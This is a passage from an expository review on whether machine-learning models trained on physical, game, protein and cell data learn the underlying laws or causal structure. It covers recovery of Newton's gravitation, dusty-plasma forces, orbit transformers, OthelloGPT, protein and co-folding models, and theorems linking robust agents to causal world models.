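*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar method to real orbits. The researchers trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) to predict each body's acceleration. They didn't supply the masses, so the network had one adjustable number for each body and divided the total force on the body by that number.

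The symbolic regression program tested more than 100 million formulas against the network's forces. The one with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation:

F = −GM₁M₂r/r³

The r in the numerator is the separation vector, so the strength of the force falls with the square of the distance. The masses fitted with the network were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network, whose predicted orbits began to drift off course after several months.

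The largest errors in mass were for bodies that barely pull on anything else, such as Venus, which has no moons. The force of gravity on a planet is proportional to its mass, and its acceleration is that force divided by the same mass, so the mass cancels out. We can therefore find a planet's mass from orbits only by observing how it moves other bodies. Better methods for reading the network can't recover a quantity that barely affects the data.

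Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law of gravitation without building in other physics. Their model divides force by mass to get acceleration, which is Newton's second law, and makes the forces between any two bodies equal and opposite, which is his third. They gave the network only relative positions and randomly rotated the data during training, which trained it to treat all directions alike. The network had to find only how the force depends on distance and the two masses, whereas Newton also had to work out the laws of motion.

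In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think that such assumptions explain why these systems recovered physical laws when a general-purpose transformer trained on orbits did not. Scientists usually know a good deal about a system before they study it, so a method that fills in one missing part could still be very useful. But the choice of assumptions determines which laws a network can find.

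### Unequal forces in a dusty plasma

It would have been wrong to assume that Newton's third law holds between the particles in a dusty plasma, an ionised gas with small charged particles floating in it. In the laboratory, ions stream past each particle and leave a wake below it. The wake attracts other particles, so the effective force of particle A on particle B can differ from that of B on A, and the surrounding plasma accounts for the difference.

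Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, tracked such particles in three dimensions and trained a model on their movements. They built in the second law but not the third:

acceleration = forces from other particles + force from the surroundings − drag × velocity

The forces here are already divided by the particle's mass. A separate neural network computes each of the three parts. The network for forces between particles receives their horizontal distance, their heights and a stand-in for their sizes. The researchers didn't know the sizes in advance, so they used each particle's average height, since heavier particles float lower.

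The model explained more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations, but it could have done so without separating the three parts correctly, because an error in one can cancel an error in another. To check this, Yu and colleagues worked out each particle's mass in two independent ways. The results agreed with each other and with the particles' sizes under a microscope, which is good evidence that the separate forces are right.

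They fitted a well-known formula to the forces the model had learned between pairs of particles at the same height, rather than using symbolic regression to find a new equation. Two of the fitted quantities disagreed with textbook assumptions. The first was the screening length, which measures how far a particle's force reaches before the plasma shields its charge. Textbooks assume it depends only on the plasma, but the fitted length was longer for larger particles.

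The second was the relation between a particle's charge q and its mass m:

q ∝ m^p

In the simplest theory, a particle's charge is proportional to its radius and its mass is proportional to the cube of its radius, so charge is proportional to mass to the power p, with p = 1/3. Yu and colleagues found values of p from 0.30 to 0.80, which rose with gas pressure. A particle eight times as heavy as another would have twice the charge in the simplest theory, but more than five times the charge with p = 0.80.

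These departures are among the better candidates for new knowledge from a neural network, because they concern real particles and contradict what physicists had assumed. *PNAS* published the study in 2025, and it won one of the journal's annual prizes (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026). Justin Burton, one of the senior researchers, told Emory University (2025) that the method is "not a black box". That is true of the overall equation, which the researchers wrote themselves, but the three networks inside it are ordinary neural networks. The researchers learned about the forces from the networks' outputs, not their activations.

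The fitted screening length also depends on the formula used. If the true force between two particles weakens with distance slightly differently from the formula, the fitted length could change with particle size even though the plasma's screening stays the same. The forces the model learned might then be accurate while the textbook formula, and not just the assumption about screening, was wrong.

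## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that already had much of Newtonian mechanics built in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the same law in a transformer, the general-purpose kind of network behind most language models. They trained it only to predict where planets would go next. It did this almost perfectly, but they found no sign that it had learned the law.

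### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer, which has 109 million weights, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, and the transformer learned to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays still.

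Someone who knew Newton's laws could also calculate the forces on the planets. To test whether the transformer could, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points badly. A simple method that used the planets' true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same 1%.

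They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
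| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. More likely, no short formula fits that function, so each search fit the quirks of its own sample.

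The test was also harder than it looks. In these simulations the planets don't pull on each other or noticeably move the star, so their masses can't be inferred from their orbits, as was the case for Venus in Lemos and colleagues' study. Without the masses, nobody could calculate the forces, even with Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues made up for this by adding two labelled points from each test system to the fine-tuning data, but they gave the masses directly to the simple method they used for comparison.

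Two other results suggest that the missing masses aren't the whole explanation. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces so that the largest one on each planet was 1, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move and both masses matter. Symbolic regression on its force predictions gave:

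F ∝ m₁ / e^r

This formula at least grows with one of the masses and falls with distance, but it isn't Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities someone could calculate from Newton's laws, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to learn when many patterns fit the few examples it has seen. The researchers fine-tune many copies of a network on small artificial tasks and compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. Unlike a linear probe, the method doesn't use the network's activations.

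Suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row, and a network has learned to predict the walker's next step, which can be left, right or stay. The state in this world model is the walker's position. The sequences right-right and right-stay-right both end at position 3, while right-right-right ends at position 4. In each round, the researchers label every position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the network on a few labelled sequences, and record its predictions for others. Four rounds might give these predictions:

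| Round | Right-right (position 3) | Right-stay-right (position 3) | Right-right-right (position 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network relied on position, it would always give the first two sequences the same label. One score measures how often it does:

respecting state = share of same-state pairs with the same prediction = 3/4 = 0.75

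A network could get a perfect score here by giving every sequence the same label, so another score measures whether it tells different states apart:

distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs with the same prediction = 1 − 5/8 = 0.375

Because the labels are random, even a network that relied entirely on position would give two positions the same label half the time and score about 0.5 on this measure. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that such a network gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0. On that scale, the 0.75 becomes 0.5 and the 0.375 becomes 0.75.

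A transformer trained on this walking task scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, even though its top prediction was always a legal step. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The state of an orbit consists of masses, relative positions and velocities. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues measured how far apart the transformer's predictions were. It often gave similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state. This shows that the transformer doesn't carry Newton's description of an orbit over to new tasks. The result doesn't show what the transformer relies on instead, because researchers have to propose a world model before they can test for it.

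### Ellipses and forces

Liu and colleagues examined the same transformer and traced part of its failure to the 7,000 bins. The transformer had to learn the order of the bins, just as the nuclear network had to learn the order of its proton numbers, but it learned that order only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bins' embeddings with an R² of 0.86, and in the recovered coordinates a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. A network without accurate coordinates can't accurately calculate a planet's distance from its star, which the force depends on.

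Fewer, coarser bins gave a better map. In small experiments on one-dimensional waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. But coarse bins make the predictions less precise. Liu and colleagues got better results using continuous coordinates. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew away, but adding noise to the training inputs largely solved this.

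Even with accurate coordinates, the network did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened its context, which is the number of past positions it receives. Newton's laws need only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Researchers trained networks with different contexts and used linear probes to look for the force and the measurements of the planet's elliptical orbit, such as its length and width.

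| Past positions | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network with the long context works as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. It also predicts better than the network with the short context, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose the most accurate network would therefore have chosen the one that represents force less precisely.

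Posner and colleagues cite the orbit transformer as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They think the main obstacle is how networks are trained. Liu and colleagues' results support this view, since the same kind of probe recovered the force much more precisely after the training changed.

However, nobody has shown that either network uses what the probes recovered. All the planets in this data orbit stars of the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, and two positions are enough to determine the whole ellipse. A probe could therefore calculate both quantities from either network's input.

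An intervention would be better evidence. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet's acceleration is 1 at distance 1 from the star and 0.5 at distance 1.41, and the time step is 0.2. If a researcher replaced the force encoded in the activations for the nearer planet with the weaker force, the predicted next position should move by about 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. A shift of that size would suggest that the network uses the force it encodes.

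Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. That may be true in some cases, but their short-context network would probably fail around a heavier star. Two positions aren't enough to work out a new star's mass, so the network has at most learned the pull of one particular star. A network with a longer context could in principle estimate the star's mass from the orbit.

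### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers have intervened in this way on networks that play Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues presented OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only the list of moves, but probes can recover the colour of the disc on each square from its activations.

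*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes how Li's team, and later Neel Nanda and colleagues, changed OthelloGPT's next move by editing its internal representation of the board. The network therefore uses the board it encodes. It also mostly follows the rules. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves peaks at about 7%, near the end of the game.

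Vafa and colleagues tested similar networks with the inductive bias probe and got poor results. Their transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing between states, while an untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training had made the network worse at telling boards apart on new tasks.

The trained network tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When two different boards had the same legal moves, its score for distinguishing them was 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. All five types of network in the study showed this pattern. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

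Both findings can be true of the same network. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves, and it uses an internal board to work them out. Editing a disc on that board can change which moves are legal, so the output changes. But the 100 examples used in fine-tuning fit many possible patterns, and the easiest one to learn may be based on the set of legal moves, which the network already has to produce. In the walking task, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same steps, so a network can confuse them without predicting an illegal step.

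The networks can also reuse what they learned about the board when a task requires it. Vafa and colleagues trained their transformer to predict which colour had more discs, and it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not learned Othello first. Learning Othello also helped with two other tasks that depended on the position of the discs.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe did better on these tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are negative, between about −0.5 and −0.96, so networks with better probe scores did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, though the correlations stay negative without it. At least for Othello, the probe seems to be a poor guide to how well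 a network will learn new tasks about the board.

The choice of training games also affects what a network learns. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games, rather than random ones, could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. Good players reach only a small fraction of all possible positions, so a network trained on their games can do well by learning which moves usually follow each other.

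### Pairs of motifs in proteins

No one has a complete set of rules for proteins, but researchers can alter a protein in ways that should change its shape and see whether a network's prediction changes too. ESMFold, a program built on the protein language model ESM-2, can predict a protein's shape from a single sequence. This led some researchers to wonder whether protein language models had learned the physics of folding.

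*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) argues that ESM-2 learned which amino acids tend to change together over the course of evolution, which is simpler than learning the physics of folding. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other. A network that has learned which pairs change together can therefore infer which ones touch without representing any physical forces.

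Researchers tested this with 18 shortened versions of proteins, each missing part of a structured region. One version of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of its helices. Their absence exposes oily patches to water, so the rest of the protein probably can't keep its normal shape. Yet ESMFold predicted almost the same shape for it as in the complete protein, with a typical difference of 0.81 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. AlphaFold2 and another program, OmegaFold, made similar predictions. Nobody had measured the real shapes of these shortened proteins, so the predictions are likely wrong, but this is unconfirmed.

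Next, Zhang and colleagues extracted the pair statistics from ESM-2. They changed each amino acid in a protein to every alternative and recorded how the model's predictions changed at all the other positions. Positions that strongly affect each other should be in contact. Across 1,431 proteins, 80% of the strongest long-range pairs were in contact, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model of related sequences.

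They also tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict contacts. They hid everything except two short segments that touch each other, then revealed more of the sequence. With about 16 amino acids revealed next to each segment, the model recovered half of the contacts between nearby segments. Revealing these neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing amino acids at random. In one protein, the model predicted no contact with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and recovered the contact completely with 14. Such jumps suggest that ESM-2 recognises a stored motif once enough of it is visible.

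A rough calculation shows that a network of this size could store the necessary statistics. Zhang and colleagues assume 20,000 protein families, 256 positions per protein, four contacts per position and 400 combinations of amino acids for each contact. Counting each contact once gives:

20,000 × 256 × 4 × 400 / 2 ≈ 4 billion numbers

ESM-2's performance begins to level off at about 3 billion weights. This agreement with the estimate is suggestive, but the estimate depends on round figures. The experiments don't rule out that ESM-2 also stores some complete folds.

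Physical contact causes the paired mutations, so they are good evidence of contact, and biologists can use ESM-2 to find contacts they did not know about. But cutting two helices out of myoglobin changes the physics without changing the evolutionary record of the remaining part, so the prediction stays the same when it should change.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold learned more than this. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) used it to rank candidate structures without giving it evolutionary data showing which amino acids change together. Its confidence was a good guide to which candidates were close to the real structure. They conclude that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function, a score that is best for the most stable shapes, but that it still needs the evolutionary data to search for those shapes.

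If they are right, a network can use evolutionary statistics to narrow the search for a structure and something closer to physics to score the structures it finds. Ovchinnikov also worked on the ESM-2 study, and the two conclusions are compatible because they concern different networks. But Zhang and colleagues found that AlphaFold had predicted an implausible structure for a shortened form of myoglobin, with a confidence of 94 out of 100. AlphaFold normally uses evolutionary data, which may have influenced that score.

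### Ligands in destroyed binding sites

Newer programs, called co-folding models, predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. Drug designers want to use them to see how a possible drug would fit its target. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of these models, including AlphaFold3, by destroying the place where the ligand binds.

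In one test, Masters and colleagues altered CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy carrier ATP. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and all four models still put ATP in the same place. They then tried phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. Two models left ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it only partly. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. A third set of replacements, chosen to differ as much as possible from the original amino acids, also failed to move ATP out.

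Masters and colleagues checked these predictions with physics-based simulations. ATP was in the binding site 61% of the time with the normal protein, 42% with glycine, and never with either of the other replacements. With glycine, ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, so that result is weak evidence against the models. The results for the other two replacements are much stronger evidence.

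CDK2 was in the models' training data, which might explain why they kept ATP in its usual place. But three of the four models did the same with MEK1, which was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold3 on 285 other protein–ligand pairs. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, it kept the ligand in the same position after each kind of change. Its confidence was of little use in identifying these cases.

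They suggest this happens because most of these programs look up related proteins and use them as part of the input. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so most of the input stays the same. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports this explanation, finding that the accuracy of co-folding models depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data.

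The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it harder for glucose to bind to its enzyme. AlphaFold3 gradually moved the glucose out of the pocket. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after a single methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. In their simulation, however, glucose was still bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% of the time with two. Chai-1 may therefore have reacted too strongly, and moving a ligand doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned the physics.

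### Genes that are active together

Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Biologists hope these models can predict how a cell would respond if a gene were switched off or made more active. These responses are difficult to learn from undisturbed cells. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other, or because a third gene controls both.

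*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined the attention weights of two of these models, scGPT and Geneformer. These weights determine how much one gene's representation draws on another's. In early layers they reflected which proteins interact, and in later layers they reflected which genes regulate others.

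But the weights did not help predict the effects of altering genes. Predictions based on them had an AUROC of 0.70, no better than plain correlations between genes' activity, while simple measures of individual genes reached 0.81 to 0.88. Removing the parts of the network that seemed to carry information about regulation did not make its predictions worse, though other parts might have compensated for the loss.

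Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested the predictions directly. They used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human cancer cells. Seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other pairs. The researchers compared them with a rule that just adds up the separate effects of genes A and B:

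activity with both = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

If a third gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5 and rises to 7 with A and to 6 with B, the rule predicts 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 with both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

The rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. A good model should have an advantage there, but none of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts normal activity. In a separate test on genes whose alteration was not in the training data, no model consistently did better than predicting the average result of the other experiments.

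These tests used only four data sets, all from cancer cells or other laboratory cell lines, but later work has found similar problems. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten data sets. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), no model was best throughout, and models that sorted cells into types well did not necessarily predict the effects of altering genes well. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent benchmarks in which foundation models do better than simple methods on some measures, and describes the question as unsettled.

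*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why simple methods can match these models. It examines a design in which one network represents the undisturbed cells and another predicts how they respond. For each altered gene, the first attention layer of the second network adds nearly the same numbers to every cell's representation. Much of what the first network learned about differences between cells may therefore barely affect the predicted response.

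The kind of training data also mattered. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests on newly altered genes, the only approach that consistently beat the others was a simple linear model that represented each altered gene using results from a separate set of gene-alteration experiments. Training on millions of undisturbed cells gave only a small advantage over random numbers. The experiments were more useful because biologists had altered genes and measured the effects.

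## When a good predictor must represent causes

AlphaFold3 predicts well how ligands bind to normal proteins, but it often still puts a ligand in the same place after researchers have altered the protein so that the ligand should no longer fit. A program that got both cases right would seem to need to represent some of what causes binding. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that make this intuition precise.

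### Doing well after the environment changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent, a system that chooses actions to score well on a task, in an environment made up of variables. A causal model of the environment has arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, and specifies the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Someone changes the environment, for example by holding one variable at a fixed value, and tells the agent what they changed. The agent's regret is how far its average score after the change falls short of the best possible average.

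Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret after any such change, or any random mixture of changes, its choices determine the causal model exactly. If its regret is small, its choices determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

Suppose again that the pressure drops on 20% of days, and that the barometer's needle falls on 90% of those days and 5% of the others. A model in which the pressure moves the needle fits these records, but so does one in which the needle moves the pressure. In the second model, the needle falls on 22% of days, and the pressure drops on about 82% of those days and 3% of the others. Both models predict that the needle and the pressure fall together on 18% of days, and they agree on every other combination too, so we couldn't tell them apart from these records, however long we kept them.

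Suppose an agent decides each morning whether fishing boats stay in port. It sees the needle but not the pressure. Keeping the boats in carries a loss of 1. Sending them out carries a loss of 2 if the pressure drops and 0 if it doesn't, so the boats should stay in when the chance of a drop is above 50%. The table gives that chance on a morning when the needle is down.

| What the agent knows | If pressure moves the needle | If the needle moves the pressure |
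|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the barometer | 82% | 82% |
| Somebody pushed the needle down | 20% | 82% |

On ordinary mornings the agent can use either model. To choose well after somebody pushes the needle, it needs the right one.

The proof turns such choices into numbers. A researcher tells the agent that somebody has pushed the needle down and, with probability 1 − q, has also forced the pressure to drop. If p is the chance of a drop when somebody pushes only the needle, then:

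chance of a pressure drop = q × p + (1 − q)

The researcher raises q from 0 and notes the value at which the agent starts sending the boats out. At that point the chance is 50%, so p = 1 − 0.5/q. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.2, which is how often the pressure drops anyway, so pushing the needle down has no effect on the pressure.

A different mixture tests the opposite direction. With probability q, somebody forces the pressure to drop and leaves the needle alone. Otherwise, they hold the pressure steady and push the needle down. If the agent, seeing the needle down, switches at q = 0.526, then the needle falls 90% of the time when somebody forces the pressure to drop. Another mixture would show that it falls 5% of the time when somebody holds the pressure steady. Since forcing the pressure to drop makes the needle fall more often, the arrow must run from the pressure to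 the needle.

Regret makes these estimates less precise. If the agent's average loss can exceed the minimum by 0.1, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, which puts p between 11% and 27%. With a regret of 0.01, p is between 19% and 21%.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't see. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal only part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect the variables that determine its score, which is true of a network that labels images but not of a robot. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites an extension to tasks where actions do affect those variables.

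The researcher also has to know the variables and the scoring rule beforehand, and can then infer the causal arrows and probabilities from the agent's choices. In biology, working out which variables matter is often much of the problem.

Richens and Everitt suggest that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a system that is capable and robust enough. But it is hard to know whether a system is robust enough. To measure its regret after an intervention, scientists need to know what the intervention does, and knowing this for every intervention would already give them the causal model. In practice, they could test the system on some interventions and trust it on the rest. The extracted model would then be a hypothesis, though perhaps a very good one.

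### Agents that reach long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that face a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of estimates of these probabilities.

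A goal can consist of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine every P with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 8 percentage points when n is 51, and about 2 points when n is 1,001.

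The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches options. Suppose a lever opens a gate 20% of the time. A researcher offers the agent two ways to succeed over 50 pulls: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Each option starts with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which one it chose. The gate will probably open more than 9 times but probably not more than 10. A perfect agent therefore switches options when r rises from 9 to 10, and 10 out of 50 gives the lever's probability of 0.2.

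An agent whose goals concern only the next moment doesn't need a world model. To open a gate on its next move, it has to identify the lever most likely to work, but it doesn't need to work out how likely each lever is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

They also tried their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The estimates improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state. But if every state looks the same to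 the agent, its choices may not depend on the probabilities at all.

A world model of this kind captures less than a causal model. If the pressure and the needle change in the same time step, the list of probabilities is consistent with either one causing the other, and an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is the cause. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed one. Such a world model also captures less than a scientific law. The orbit transformer predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, which is close to having a world model in this sense, but it showed no sign of Newton's law.

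### Behaviour and activations

Both theorems concern what someone can recover from an agent's choices, and neither shows where the knowledge is inside the agent. Suppose the agent that manages the fishing boats is a printed table with a thousand rows, each giving a value of q and the right choice for that value. The 20% isn't written anywhere in the table, and a reader can work it out only from the row where the choices change.

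A network's activations must carry enough information to produce its choices, so they contain the causal model in the same sense as the table does. But the theorems don't imply that a probe could find the 20%, or that any feature of a sparse autoencoder would correspond to the arrow. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Because the method relies on behaviour, it works even when a company keeps its model's weights private.

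### What observation leaves open

The theorems describe what a robust agent must have learned, but training may never produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about finding the variables themselves. Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc using two independent factors, its brightness z₁ and its size z₂. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same pictures could come from a program with two different factors:

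u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A network given only the pictures cannot determine which pair the program used, even though changing the brightness alone changes both u₁ and u₂. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent factors. Recovering the true factors therefore requires assumptions about the data and the method.

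They also trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods designed to separate such factors. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and nobody could pick out the good networks without knowing the true factors, which a scientist looking for unknown variables would not know.

Interventions can supply the missing information. Fixing the brightness at 2 makes z₁ constant and does not affect z₂, but it moves the averages of both u₁ and u₂ from 0 to about 1.4. A method that looks for factors that experiments can change one at a time would therefore reject the mixed pair. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that undisturbed data and data from one experiment on each cause can be enough to identify two hidden causes. The proof does not require knowing which experiment changed which cause, but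 it needs further technical conditions and does not determine the causes' names or scales. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) finds that when an experiment holds a cause at a fixed value, researchers may need to repeat it at several values.

Most of these proofs assume that experimenters have altered every hidden cause, which *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) describes as rare in work on cells. A method can also find the hidden variables, apart from their order and scale, and still produce a causal model that misdescribes what the interventions do, as in a case constructed in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025).

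### Models that agree

If networks with different designs and training data end up with similar representations, the cause may be the world they all learn from. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that models converge on a shared representation of that reality as they improve.

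Researchers often measure similarity by comparing neighbours. For each input, they list the k inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculate:

overlap = number of inputs on both lists / k

Other measures compare all the distances at once. Two maps could show the same towns as closest to each other but show different distances between the continents.

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores chance would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours after the correction, but most of the trend in the global measures disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction can remove the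 global trend because of how it handles the best score across many layers. Whether models converge globally is therefore unsettled.

The most relevant test for science is *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 59 models, including models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models took molecules as text and others took the atoms' three-dimensional positions, yet their representations were more alike than those of any language and vision models in Huh and colleagues' study. Models that predicted the energy of materials better also had representations more similar to those of the best model, UMA Medium.

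Shared data could explain part of this trend. Edamadaka and colleagues measured it on materials from the OMat24 data set, which UMA Medium and many of the other models had trained on. Training on OMat24 should make a model more accurate on these materials and more similar to UMA Medium. However, the trend also appeared within families of models, including some whose members had the same training data but differed in size.

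The training data clearly affected how alike the models were. On familiar materials, two models trained on the same data were more alike, despite their different designs, than two models with the same design trained on different data. The energies in the main data sets come from approximate quantum calculations, so models could converge on the errors of those calculations as well as on the physics.

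Almost all the models made poor predictions on large molecules unlike the materials they had trained on, but by global measures their representations were more alike than on familiar materials. The representations clustered by model design instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that they had collapsed and lacked important chemical information. A researcher who treated agreement between models as evidence of accuracy would therefore have trusted them more on these molecules, even though their predictions were poor.

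The MACE-OFF models predicted the energies of small molecules well, but their representations were unlike those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think these models learned something that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and note that the models did worse on a broader test. But the difference may instead come from the training data, since MACE-OFF trained on molecules and most of the other good models trained on materials.

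Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

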